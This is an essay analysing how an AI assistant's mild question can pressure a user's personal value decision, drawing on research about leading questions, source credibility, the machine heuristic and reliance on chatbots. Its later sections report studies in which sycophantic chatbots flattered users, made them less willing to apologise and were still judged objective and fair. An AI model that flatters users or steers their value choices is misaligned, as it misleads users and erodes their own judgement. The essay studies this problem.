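# How an AI's Perceived Authority Can Turn Its Questions into Pressure

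## The claim and the terms it uses

AI assistants are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. More than a billion people use them each month, as Cheng, Lam and colleagues note in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), and some of them ask about personal decisions, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is the right one. An assistant can sway such a decision by giving advice, and it may also do so just by asking a question. People often assume an assistant is well informed and impartial, so they may think its question implies a judgement and defer to that judgement, even when the choice depends on their own values.

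Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that she is turning down a promotion because the new job would take up her evenings, which she wants to keep for her choir. The assistant replies, "Are you sure you won't regret that?"

She can hear this as a request for information. The assistant does not know how firmly she has decided, and her answer affects whether it should draft a polite refusal or help her think the decision through. If she hears the question this way, an honest "yes" is a complete answer. But she can also hear it as a judgement that she is making a mistake. Then "yes" hardly seems enough, and she starts to defend herself or wonders what the assistant has noticed that she has missed.

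The wording alone does not show which of the two is meant. Thomas Hobbes similarly argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that "do this" can be either a command or advice, and that people tell which by looking at who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion. A line of text from a program gives the woman less of this context than a face-to-face conversation with a friend would.

### Value questions

A value question is a question about what is worth wanting or doing, which facts alone do not settle. Whether to take the promotion is one. The salary, how late the meetings run and the chance that the firm will make the offer again all bear on it, but she could know all of these and still have to decide how much the singing matters to her. Cheng and colleagues similarly describe many of the personal questions people ask assistants as having no agreed right answer, with the choice depending on changing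 circumstances, incomplete information and the person's own values.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, holds a stronger view of choices like this. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls two options "on a par" when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects. Her examples are physician or architect, city or country, and children or a career, and choir or promotion could be another. She denies that a person may settle such a choice by tossing a coin, but says the person can commit to one option. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she explains that this commitment creates a new reason in the option's favour, and that no machine can exercise this power on someone's behalf.

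If that is right, there may be no better option for the assistant to identify before the woman commits herself. Chang presents this as a break with the assumption, common in ethics, law and economics, that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. The choir choice is a value question even if Chang is wrong, because which option is better for this woman would still depend on what she cares about.

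The word "regret" complicates the claim because it has a factual side. Whether she will feel regret in five years is a forecast about her feelings, and an assistant might conceivably know something useful about that. Whether the regret would prove her wrong is a separate question. The philosophical paper *Anticipated Emotions and Emotional Valence* argues that the mere fact that someone will feel regretful afterwards gives her little or no reason to act. Dana Howard, writing about medical decisions, thinks it can be both rational and authentic to take future regret into account, but she also denies that a prediction of regret indicates a coming mistake. On her account, the prediction makes a person confront the possibility that the choice will change her values in ways she cannot now anticipate.

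The woman might refuse the post, drift away from the choir two years later and then wish she had the money. Her regret alone would not show that she had chosen badly.

### Perceived authority

Perceived authority is the standing a listener gives a source they believe is knowledgeable and impartial, whether or not it is. The woman may suppose that the assistant has learned more about careers than anyone she knows and has nothing to gain from her answer, whereas her manager wants to fill the post and her conductor wants to keep an alto. Hobbes looked for similar qualities in a counsellor, who should have long experience with the matter at hand and no interests that conflict with those of the person he advises.

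Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, separates accounts of authority on which the source must in fact be better placed to know from accounts based on whether someone perceives it that way. He adopts a definition that requires both actual superiority and a person who correctly believes in it. Whether the assistant is in fact better placed to know matters a good deal for whether the woman ought to listen, but much less for whether its question influences her, since a badly informed assistant would influence her just as much if she could not tell.

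Authority over belief also differs from authority to command. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while an employer's order gives the employee a reason to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls these theoretical and practical authority. On the common view, the duty to follow a legitimate command comes from its source, whatever its content. Some theorists add that a command sets aside certain competing reasons instead of merely outweighing them. A manager's instruction might set aside the fact that another task would be more efficient, but it need not set aside the fact that the assigned task is dangerous, because that may lie beyond the manager's authority.

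The woman's employer can, within limits, order her to stay late on a Thursday, but the assistant cannot order her to do anything, and she has no duty to follow what it seems to favour. Hobbes thought nobody has a duty to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. So any authority the assistant has over her must be the kind a doctor has.

Even that fits awkwardly, because the assistant, unlike a doctor giving a diagnosis, has asserted nothing. In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) considers someone who copies a neighbour's gardening techniques. She is not obeying the neighbour, who has not told her to do anything. McMyler argues that holding a belief without telling it to anyone is not an exercise of authority either. By that standard, the assistant exercises no authority when it asks its question. The woman may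 still guess at a belief behind the question and treat her guess like a diagnosis.

### Deference, verdicts and pressure

Deference is adopting a view because of who seems to hold it rather than for reasons one has weighed. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions as readily as a map app gives directions, and asks why relying on it seems worse than relying on the map. In his account, whether someone is deferring depends on what sustains the belief. A person who forms a belief because of someone else's word is not deferring if she then holds it for reasons of her own.

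If the assistant's question reminds the woman that her conductor is about to retire and the choir may fold, and she takes the post for that reason, she has not deferred to the assistant. She would still hold her new view if she learned that the assistant meant nothing by asking. She does defer if she comes to see her refusal as a mistake only because the assistant seems to think it is one.

Howell also notes that people can defer in action without deferring in belief. He might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming an opinion on whether it looks best. The woman could likewise give way to the assistant's supposed view and accept the promotion to be safe, while still believing that the choir matters more. Giving way therefore covers a change of choice as well as a change of mind.

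It also matters what she defers about. Howell finds little wrong with taking someone's word on the facts behind a decision, such as how often firms repeat an offer. He is somewhat troubled by letting another person weigh values one already holds, as when a believer asks a priest whether honesty or honouring one's parents should come first. He is most troubled by adopting a new value on someone's word, as the woman would if she accepted the assistant's view that ambition ranks above music. She cannot tell from the bare question which of these she would be doing, because she does not know whether any doubt behind it concerns her firm, her priorities or the worth of choirs.

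A verdict is a judgement that the listener takes as settling the matter. The woman hears one if she reads the question, concludes that refusing would be a mistake, and stops weighing the matter. The idea is close to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority. As McMyler sets it out, an authority settles a question for people by giving them a reason that replaces their own reasons. Lange argues that users should instead add the output of a reliable AI system to their own reasons. Chang observes that people who receive information from a machine can treat it as settling things, ignore it, or do something in between. A verdict in this sense is partly the listener's doing. If a colleague had asked the woman the same question, she might have treated it as one more opinion.

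Pressure is the influence a question has on a choice beyond any reason or information it supplies. If the question reminds her of the conductor's retirement, whatever weight that fact deserves is not pressure. The remaining influence is pressure, and it might come from the discomfort of carrying on despite apparent disapproval, or from a doubt about her own judgement that nothing in the question supports.

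Philosophers have written about pressure mostly in connection with manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a view that places influence on a scale from rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give an example from the middle of this scale. A doctor has made clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that taking it is best, but agrees because it is awkward and difficult to resist someone in the doctor's position.

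The woman's case is milder, because the assistant has expressed no displeasure and she can close the window whenever she likes. Some of the accounts in that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reserve the word "manipulation" for deliberate influence, but a question can put pressure on someone even if nobody intended it to. Pressure is therefore easier to establish than manipulation, and it is a less serious charge. It also doesn't matter whether the woman was right about the choir, since the question may still have worked as pressure even if she gives in and the promotion turns out very well.

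### The argument in five premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs:

1. A question conveys something about what the asker thinks.
2. It conveys more when the asker seems informed and impartial.
3. People see AI assistants as informed and impartial, even on value questions.
4. People tend to give way to what they take an AI assistant to think.
5. On value questions, what the assistant knows does not justify giving way.

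Conclusion: a mild question from an AI assistant can work as pressure.

In the choir case, the woman reads a doubt into the question. She takes the doubt seriously because she thinks the assistant knows about careers and has no stake in hers, so she accepts the post after all. If nothing the assistant knows justified that decision, the question influenced her more than any reason it gave her would justify.

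Premises 1 to 4 are empirical claims about how people hear questions, what they believe about machines and what they do as a result, so evidence could overturn any of them. Two ideas from psychology may explain premises 3 and 4. The machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and less biased than people, may explain premise 3. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking and judging for oneself, may explain premise 4. Premise 5 is philosophical, because counting how many people follow their assistants would not show whether they are right to do so.

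The conclusion is only that a question "can" work as pressure, so it needs weaker premises than a claim that questions usually do. The argument could still fail. Premise 4 might be true of outright advice but false of questions, since a person who would obey "take the job" may ignore "are you sure?". Premise 3 might hold for tax and medicine but not for choirs, if the woman thinks the assistant is an expert on salaries but knows nothing about singing. And an assistant that has only just met her has an obvious innocent reason to ask, which could weaken the inference from its question to its opinion.

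The argument needs premise 5 to get from influence to pressure. Without it, the other four premises describe something patients do with good doctors every day, to their benefit. Part of premise 5's appeal comes from cases in which the person who defers already knows the relevant non-moral facts. In *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, Melanie asks Maggie, who has expertise on the subject, whether eating meat is wrong, and adopts her answer without asking for the arguments. If Melanie already knows every relevant non-moral fact that Maggie knows, her deference seems off in a way that a tourist taking directions from a stranger does not. Whether to keep one's evenings for a choir is not a moral question in the narrow sense, but Howell finds deference about beauty similarly fishy, and thinks deference about other questions of value may be too.

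Premise 5 is most open to objection when the values in question are the woman's own. An assistant that had talked with her for two years might weigh her priorities more steadily than she does at the end of a bad week. Anyone who defends the premise has to explain why the assistant's knowledge of her would not then be a good reason for her to defer to it.

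## What a question tells the listener, and how the asker's standing changes it

Premise 1 is that a question conveys something about what the asker thinks, and premise 2 is that it conveys more when the asker seems informed and impartial. A question asserts nothing, so the woman with the choir would have to work out the assistant's view from "Are you sure you won't regret that?" She might notice an assumption in the question, infer that the assistant had a reason to ask it, or hear it as a polite way of telling her to think again. Psychologists studied all three possibilities long before people could ask chatbots about personal decisions, mostly with humans asking the questions.

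### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "Why did you give up?" presupposes that you gave up, and anyone who answers directly accepts this. Someone who never gave up has to challenge the question instead of answering it, which is more work and can seem rude.

People sometimes remember a question's presupposition as a fact. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory Pragmatic Constraints*, describe an experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a short film shot from inside a moving car. She then asked some of them, "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The film showed no school bus. A week later, those people were more likely to remember one than people whose questions hadn't mentioned it.

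The assistant's question presupposes very little. A person can only regret something she has done, so "regret that" presupposes that the woman will turn down the promotion, as she has just said she will. "Are you sure" leaves open whether she is right to be sure, and the wording does not presuppose that she will regret her decision.

Other wordings would presuppose a judgement. "What will you do when you start to regret it?" treats the regret as certain. "Why are you putting a hobby ahead of your career?" assumes that the choir is a hobby and that only the job could be her career. If the assistant asked either question, she could point to the slanted words. She could not do that with "Are you sure you won't regret that?", so if this question conveys a judgement, most of it must come from something other than presupposition.

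### Why the asker asked

Conjectural evidence is what listeners infer from the mere fact that someone asked a question, assuming the asker had grounds for it. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) introduces the idea with a judge who asks someone called Maxwell why he assaulted his teacher. Most people who overhear this will decide to avoid Maxwell, though the judge has given no evidence against him.

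Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who treated conversation as a joint effort in which speakers try to follow certain rules. One rule, the maxim of quality, is to say only what one has evidence for. People who expect the judge to follow it will suppose that he knows of an assault.

Grice's maxim governs statements, and Swann and colleagues extend it to the premises inside questions. Unlike the judge's question, the assistant's has no such premise, so the woman needs a longer chain of reasoning. The assistant asked about regret when it could simply have drafted her refusal. A helpful speaker does not bring up regret without some reason to think it likely, so she can infer that the assistant probably has a reason to think she will regret refusing.

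The step about likelihood is the weak one. A helpful speaker might also bring up regret because it would be painful, even if it is unlikely, or because the speaker asks everyone who is about to turn something down.

Swann and colleagues tested whether people draw conclusions from questions alone. They recorded interviews between pairs of women students. Each interviewer asked six questions probing for extroversion, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?", and six probing for introversion, including one about a time the respondent felt left out of a social group.

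In the first experiment, 155 male students acted as observers. Some heard only the interviewer's questions, some only the answers and some both, and a control group heard no interview. The observers rated the respondent on ten seven-point scales, and the researchers averaged the ratings so that a higher number meant a more extroverted impression. The control group's average was 4.40. Without hearing the respondent speak, observers who heard only the extrovert questions gave her an average of 4.98, and those who heard only the introvert questions gave her 3.77.

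These observers readily called the questions biased, and the more biased an observer thought they were, the more extreme that observer's impression of the respondent tended to be, with a correlation of .41. Swann and colleagues suggest that observers assumed an interviewer who asked such one-sided questions must have known something.

A second experiment, with 198 observers, tested this explanation. The researchers told half the observers that the interviewer had never met the respondent and had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. They told the other half nothing about where the questions came from. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

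| What observers heard | Introvert questions | Extrovert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Experiment 1: answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Experiment 1: questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |
| Experiment 2, no origin given: questions only | 3.74 | 5.05 |
| Experiment 2, no origin given: answers only | 3.63 | 4.81 |
| Experiment 2, no origin given: questions and answers | 3.95 | 5.17 |
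| Experiment 2, fishbowl: questions only | 4.12 | 4.10 |
| Experiment 2, fishbowl: answers only | 3.87 | 4.89 |
| Experiment 2, fishbowl: questions and answers | 3.81 | 4.76 |

Among observers who heard only the questions, the fishbowl story eliminated a gap of 1.31 points. These observers heard the same recording whether or not they were told the story, so the questions' wording cannot explain the difference. Observers who heard the answers relied on them regardless of what they believed about the fishbowl, even though the questions had steered those answers.

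One result fits the explanation less well. Of the 99 observers who learned nothing about where the questions came from, 59 said the interviewer knew nothing about the respondent, but only 29 thought she had picked the questions at random. (Some of these observers had heard only the answers.) People may assume that a questioner has a reason for asking without assuming that she has any particular information. If so, the assistant's question could influence the woman even though they have only just met.

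The observers, however, were third parties who knew almost nothing about the respondent, so the questions were most of their evidence. The woman is being asked about herself, and she has a lifetime of other evidence. The observers also heard six questions that all favored the same conclusion, several of them containing presuppositions, while she has read one mild question.

Daniel Wegner and others (1981), whose research on innuendo in the media Swann and colleagues summarise, studied wording closer to the assistant's. People who came across questions like "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?", which does not presuppose that he did, still tended to conclude that the person was guilty. So did people who read a denial, such as "Maxwell did not strike his teacher." Apparently, raising the possibility can be enough. An assistant that told the woman "I'm not saying you'll regret it" might unsettle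 her too.

Swann and colleagues also reexamined 40 interviews from an earlier study to see how people answer leading questions. About half the questioning probed for a trait that the respondent did not have. Respondents accepted the premise of the question 97% of the time, and having the trait made little difference. People do sometimes reject the premise, as when a very introverted interviewee answered the question about livening up parties by claiming never to have been to one.

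Answering questions can change how people describe themselves. In an unpublished study by Swann and C. A. Hill, participants answered ten questions that probed for extroversion or ten that probed for introversion. Those who had answered the extrovert questions then described themselves as relatively extroverted, and the others as relatively introverted. The effect disappeared within several days, though Swann and colleagues think repeated questioning might permanently change how people see themselves.

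This is the closest the research comes to the woman's position, but the influence may have worked differently. The participants had given ten answers recalling their own outgoing or reserved behaviour, so they may have persuaded themselves. Something similar could happen if the assistant asked the woman to list what she would miss about the promotion. Her reasons would be real, though one-sided, so the list's influence would not all be pressure. She could answer "Are you sure?" with just a yes or a no, without giving any reasons.

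### A question as a polite instruction

An indirect request is a way of asking someone to do something without an explicit command. In an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a diner who says "This soup needs salt" may be both stating a fact about the soup and, by stating it, asking a companion to pass the salt.

Some indirect requests, such as "Can you turn on the heater?", are so familiar that listeners barely have to interpret them. Others, such as "It's cold in here", leave the listener to infer that someone should do something about the cold. Trott and Bergen (2018) contrast these examples in *Individual Differences in Mentalizing Capacity Predict Indirect Request Comprehension*. As their title indicates, how people understand such requests depends partly on how well they reason about other minds. Two users could therefore disagree about whether the same question from an assistant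 hinted at anything.

"Are you sure you won't regret that?" could be an indirect request to reconsider. A parent who says "Are you sure you want to wear that?" is seldom gathering information. When a computer displays "Are you sure?" before deleting a file, the message is only there to get confirmation, and users don't take it as a preference for keeping the file. The woman has encountered both uses, and because an assistant talks like a person but runs on a computer, its question could plausibly be meant either way.

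Barr and Kelly (1997), in *Nonverbal Factors in Understanding and Remembering Indirect Requests*, studied what leads listeners to hear a remark as a request. They showed 16 students videotaped scenes between two roommates, each ending in a remark that might or might not be a hint. In one, Bill has forgotten to buy burgers for a party, and Adam, who is on his bicycle, tells him to go and get them. Bill protests that the store is "clear across town". The students wrote down what they would say or do in response.

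When the speaker kept normal eye contact, students treated the remark as a request 40% of the time. The figure rose to 71% when he pointed at the object, such as the bicycle, and to 75% when he also looked at it. A typed question comes without pointing or looking, so the woman lacks some of the cues that helped these students. But even without gestures, the students heard requests fairly often.

Barr and Kelly then checked whether hints distort memory. When students who had watched the scenes tried to recall the speaker's exact words, they sometimes remembered the implied request instead, such as "Can I have the bottle opener?" for "This isn't a twist-off." They made this mistake 10% of the time when the speaker had both looked and pointed, but never when he had done neither. The experiment gives no sign that words alone have this effect, so it doesn't support the claim that people remember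 an assistant's question as advice, for example by recalling "Are you sure you won't regret that?" as "It told me I'd regret it."

People are also more inclined to look for an indirect meaning when someone of high status addresses someone of lower status, according to a 1994 study by Thomas Holtgraves that Barr and Kelly summarise. Listeners are more likely to hear "Has the mail come yet?" as a request to go and check when a manager asks an employee than when one employee asks another. This question is not a standard way of making a request, unlike "Can you check the mail?", so the listener has to rely on who is asking.

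This effect seems to support premise 2, but the reason for it does not apply well to the assistant. Listeners hear a request in the manager's question because managers can make demands on employees. The assistant has no authority to command the woman, and if anything she gives it instructions. If status works only in this way, "Are you sure you won't regret that?" should sound more like an instruction when her manager asks it than when the assistant does, however much the assistant seems to know about careers.

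A gentle question from a superior can also cause offence. In *The Interactive Effects of Request Form and Speaker Status*, Becker, Kimmel and Bevill (1989) had people rate speakers who made requests in different forms. They found that the effect of status on how polite or arrogant a speaker seemed depended on the form of the request, and concluded that listeners find unexpectedly indirect requests more impolite and sarcastic. So if the woman believes the assistant has a firm opinion, she may take its mild question as condescension and feel more judged than if it had told her plainly that she was making a mistake.

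### Could a question be a verdict?

A request to reconsider leaves the decision open, so the woman would be under more pressure if she heard the question as a finding that she was wrong. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin called utterances that deliver findings "verdictives". A jury that convicts, an umpire who calls a batsman out and a doctor who diagnoses measles all issue verdictives, and so does anyone who gives an estimate or an appraisal. The finding can concern fact or value, and it need not be final.

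Austin distinguished verdictives, in which the speaker judges that something is so, from exercitives, in which the speaker decides that it is to be so. A jury's verdict of guilty is a verdictive, and the judge's sentence is an exercitive. If the assistant told the woman "That would be a mistake", it would be issuing a verdictive about a value question. Austin put "ask" in a separate class, the expositives, which people use to conduct conversations and arguments.

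"Are you sure you won't regret that?" cannot be a verdictive under this classification, because it delivers no finding. If the woman objected that she was not making a mistake, the assistant could truthfully reply that it never said she was.

That makes the question harder to challenge. People can challenge a verdictive, as when a patient asks what a diagnosis is based on or a batsman complains that the umpire couldn't see. If the assistant had said "I think you'll regret this", the woman could have asked why, and a weak answer would have given her reason to dismiss the warning. Because it asked a question instead, she has to guess what it concluded and why, and she may assume it has better reasons than it does.

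A question can therefore still lead the woman to a verdict, provided she supplies the judgement herself. But it cannot do everything an official verdictive does. Austin pointed out that when an umpire gives a batsman out, the batsman is out, even if the decision is incorrect. The assistant holds no such office, so nothing it says or asks could make it a mistake for the woman to keep her evenings.

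### How much trust in the asker matters

Psychologists study how people respond to speakers who seem informed and impartial as part of research on source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a source is. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, measured trustworthiness by asking Yale students to rate a list of people and publications. About 94% rated the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer trustworthy, and about 1% said the same of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

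Five days later, the students read short articles on current topics. Different students read the same article with different names at the end. The articles produced a net change of opinion towards the author's conclusion in 23.0% of cases under a trusted name, compared with 6.6% under a distrusted one. The students learned the facts equally well either way. The advantage of a trusted name varied a lot by topic. On whether a nuclear-powered submarine was practical yet, Oppenheimer's name produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda*'s produced none, but on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist's name produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine's.

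After four weeks, the trusted sources' overall advantage had almost disappeared. Agreement with them had fallen, and agreement with the distrusted sources had risen. Hovland and Weiss suggest that the students no longer connected the content with its source, so distrust no longer kept them from agreeing. A woman who brushed off a question from a chatbot she distrusted might likewise start worrying about regret a month later. This is a guess, because the experiment tested assertions rather than questions.

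Dodd and Bradshaw showed 106 students six slides of a staged car accident and then gave them a questionnaire. Some versions contained false presuppositions, such as a question about whether "the bushes on the southeast corner" could have blocked a driver's view, when there were no bushes. Two days later, the researchers asked the students whether they had seen four objects that were not in the slides.

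Students whose questionnaire did not mention the four objects claimed to have seen 0.43 of them on average. The average was 0.94 among students whose questions falsely presupposed the objects and who were not told who had written the questions. Other students were told that a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had prepared the same loaded questions. They averaged 0.54, which was not significantly different from the first group's average.

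A lawyer who did not see the accident is both poorly informed and biased, so this result does not show which made the students wary. A second experiment, with 111 high-school students, better separates the two explanations. The false details came in an eyewitness account instead of a questionnaire. When the witness was a bystander, they raised the average from a baseline of 0.58 to 1.11 objects out of three. When the witness was the driver who had caused the accident, the average was 0.78, again not significantly above the baseline. The driver could see everything, so the students presumably doubted his motives, not his knowledge.

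The results with the lawyer's note call for caution, partly because the note told students to "Consider the source of these questions", a warning that people rarely get in ordinary conversation. Students who got the note were about as willing as the others to report objects that really had been in the slides, which is evidence against a possibility Dodd and Bradshaw considered, that the note had made students reluctant to say yes to anything. The effects were also small. Even when no lawyer was mentioned, the average student accepted fewer than one false object in four.

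Premise 2 faces a further difficulty, because these comparisons do not show that high standing gives a question extra force. Hovland and Weiss acknowledge that they had no neutral source, so they could not tell whether trusted names had added influence or distrusted names had taken it away. In Dodd and Bradshaw's first experiment, the questions had their full effect when they came from nobody in particular. The students did not need to think the questioner was an expert, as long as they had no reason for suspicion.

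Suspicion does not always protect people either. In Wegner's research, innuendo persuaded people less than a direct accusation did, but it still had an effect when the source had little credibility. This may be because a question contains no claim for the audience to reject, or because people who read an innuendo about a stranger have no knowledge of their own to check it against. Dodd and Bradshaw's students, by contrast, had seen the accident themselves. The woman is more like the students in this respect, since she knows what her evenings with the choir are like.

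*Language and persuasion* (Blankenship and Craig, 2007) presents a different problem for the argument. It examines tag questions, short questions at the end of a statement such as "isn't it?" or "don't you think?" The researchers gave 154 students an editorial calling for a comprehensive final exam as a graduation requirement. Some thought a high-school student had written it, and others thought a university dean had. The editorial made either strong or weak arguments, and half the versions included five tag questions.

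When the supposed author was the high-school student, tag questions lowered average support for the exam from 5.46 to 4.48 on a nine-point scale, about equally for strong and weak arguments. When it was the dean, argument strength made little difference without tag questions, with average support at 4.62 for strong arguments and 4.43 for weak ones. With tag questions, average support was 5.87 for strong arguments and 3.68 for weak ones.

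Blankenship and Craig think readers took the high-school student's "isn't it?" as self-doubt and the dean's as confidence, almost a challenge to find a flaw. This supports part of premise 2, because the same words seem to have conveyed different things depending on who used them. But the dean's readers examined the arguments more closely instead of simply deferring, and the dean lost support where the arguments were bad. An assistant's question might similarly make the woman examine her reasons for refusing, and if they are good, she could end up more confident in her choice.

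The comparison has limits. A tag question is attached to a statement, and the dean's readers had three arguments to examine. The assistant has given the woman no argument, so she can examine only her own reasons. Also, readers of the dean's editorial rated its author's credibility at an average of only 4.44 out of nine, compared with 3.78 for the high-school student, so the experiment provides little evidence about sources that people trust a great deal.

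Even people with real standing use tag questions for different purposes. Blankenship and Craig cite one study in which doctors used them to draw information out of patients and express empathy, and another in which judges, clerks and lawyers used them more often than defendants did, perhaps to show who was in control. An authority who says "You're feeling better, aren't you?" could make a defendant feel cornered, but a patient would have little reason to feel that way.

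### What survives of the two premises

Premise 1 holds up, though for the choir question it rests mainly on conjectural evidence, which requires the woman to believe that the assistant asked her about regret for some reason to do with her. If she thinks it asks everyone the same thing, its question should tell her about as much as one drawn from the fishbowl. The evidence for the premise is also much stronger for bystanders than for the person answering. For the person answering, it consists of people going along with leading questions and describing themselves differently for a few days.

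Premise 2 needs rewording. The experiments better support the claim that a question conveys less when the asker seems biased than the claim that it conveys more when the asker seems especially wise. A more defensible premise is that a question tends to keep its force unless the listener has a reason to distrust the asker, though the innuendo research suggests that it may keep some force even then.

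The weaker version still supports the argument, and it needs only a weaker form of premise 3. It may be enough that the assistant, unlike the woman's manager and conductor, seems to have no stake in how she spends her evenings, even if she doesn't regard it as an authority on careers or choirs.

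## Why people see AI as knowledgeable and impartial

Premise 3 is that people see AI assistants as informed and impartial, even on value questions. The argument may need only a weaker form of this premise, but even that would not be true of some people. They may distrust the company behind the assistant, or think a machine has no business commenting on how people spend their evenings.

### Two beliefs in one rule of thumb

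The usual explanation for trust in machines is the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are accurate and unbiased. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys, with 1,129 participants in total, to develop a questionnaire that measures it. People's descriptions of machines fell into six groups: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Because "expert" and "fair" were separate groups, a person might well believe that a machine is one without believing that it is the other.

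The first belief is about competence and the second is about impartiality, which means having neither a stake in the outcome nor a slant. The assistant has no stake, because it gains nothing if the woman leaves her choir. But it may still have a slant if it picked up from its training text the idea that sensible people accept promotions.

Researchers often measure competence and impartiality together. In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) asked people how far they agreed that work done by a machine is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate. They averaged the four answers into one score, so a high score could reflect a strong belief in machines' competence, their impartiality or both. The average was 3.79 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, so the typical participant did not quite endorse these views even before ChatGPT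 made chatbot mistakes a familiar topic.

On a value question, competence should matter less than it does in medicine or tax, because facts alone cannot settle it. Impartiality matters because it makes a doubt harder to dismiss. The woman can attribute her manager's doubts to the vacancy he has to fill, but she has no such explanation for the assistant's question.

She must also believe the assistant knows something relevant, perhaps how people in her position tend to feel a few years later, because impartiality alone wouldn't make her take its question seriously. A stranger on a bus has no stake in her career either, and she would probably shrug off the same question from him.

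### Expecting an objective answer

People seem to expect something different from a machine than from another person. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) showed online workers personal questions and asked whether each one called for information (objective advice, analysis or guidance), esteem support (such as reassurance) or emotional support (such as comfort). One group said what the person asking was mainly seeking. The other group imagined asking an AI system the question and said what they would mainly expect from it.

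For 48 questions worded to invite reassurance, workers chose information 6% of the time in the human version and 42% in the AI version. For 50 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the figures were 32% and 46%.

Part of the gap may come from the wording, because one group judged what someone wanted and the other predicted what they would get. A person could want comfort from a machine but expect analysis. In a second test, the researchers asked about the writer's intent in both versions and changed only whether they described the text as a message or as a message to an AI. Workers again associated information and guidance more with AI than with people. But in the first test, most answers in the AI version were reassurance or comfort, so many people don't expect objectivity from AI.

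Someone who expects analysis may get reassurance instead. The researchers had language models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the writers of these questions wanted validation, and the average was above 0.72. These estimates were closer to what people want from each other than to what they expect from a machine.

Users don't necessarily notice when an AI is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the effects of sycophancy, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version of this chatbot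 to treat the user's behaviour as justified and another to treat it as unjustified.

Participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI had not flattered them. In the live experiment, each chatbot had instructions to take a side before it had any information about what had happened, so neither was neutral. People could therefore tell very little about how the chatbot had treated them from how impartial it seemed.

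After the live conversations, participants who had used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated its moral character 9% higher and its reliability 8% higher than other participants rated the critical chatbot's. They were also more inclined to use it again, which is why the researchers think developers have little incentive to reduce flattery. The company behind an assistant benefits if the woman keeps using it, even though it may have no interest in whether she sings.

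If an assistant has agreed with nearly everything a user has said for months, she may have taken that agreement for an objective assessment. A question like "Are you sure you won't regret that?" would then stand out. She could reason that the assistant must have a special reason to hesitate over this plan, since it approved of her others so readily.

AI assistants may seem neutral partly because of how they write. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points to their encyclopaedic tone, their references to "studies" and their habit of presenting answers as summaries of existing views. They also have no visible race, gender or class, traits that might remind a listener that a human adviser has a particular point of view. The paper mentions research by Vicente and others in which people in medical scenarios called AI systems "objective, secure and impartial" even when those systems reproduced biases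 in their training data.

The assistant cites no studies and summarises no views in its question to the woman. Any impression that it is neutral would have to come from its other answers.

### Asking a machine to judge

People may expect objective information from a machine without wanting its judgement on their own lives. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues examined how often people ask for such judgements. They define oracle use as treating the assistant as an authority on a subjective personal question. For each of four tasks, their typology distinguishes a role in which the assistant supplies the answer from one in which it helps the user reach an answer. The table applies these roles to the choir case.

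| Task | Oracle role and example | Non-oracle role and example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why does this promotion make me anxious?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons a promotion might make someone anxious?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Will I regret turning it down?" | Deliberator: "What should I consider in working out whether I'd regret it?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
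| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: "Write a message telling the choir I'm leaving." | Editor: "Make my message to the choir warmer." |

The researchers used a language model to sort real messages into these roles. It agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but it applied the "interpreter" label too often.

The first analysis used two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and ThoughtTrace contains conversations with various assistants from 2026. In both, when people wanted to understand or judge something personal, such as whether they were being unreasonable, more than 90% of their requests were for the answer itself. When they were choosing what to do, about 45% of their requests were for a decision, and slightly more were for options.

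The researchers also recruited 52 people to run their own chat histories through an analysis tool. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. For any given person, the odds that a personal question was oracle-style rose by about 40% a year.

However, oracle-style requests did not rise significantly as a share of everything the donors typed, partly because the donors asked for less ghost-writing. In WildChat, they did not rise significantly as a share of personal questions either. But the donors' total messages doubled each year, so the number of judgements they asked for still grew quickly.

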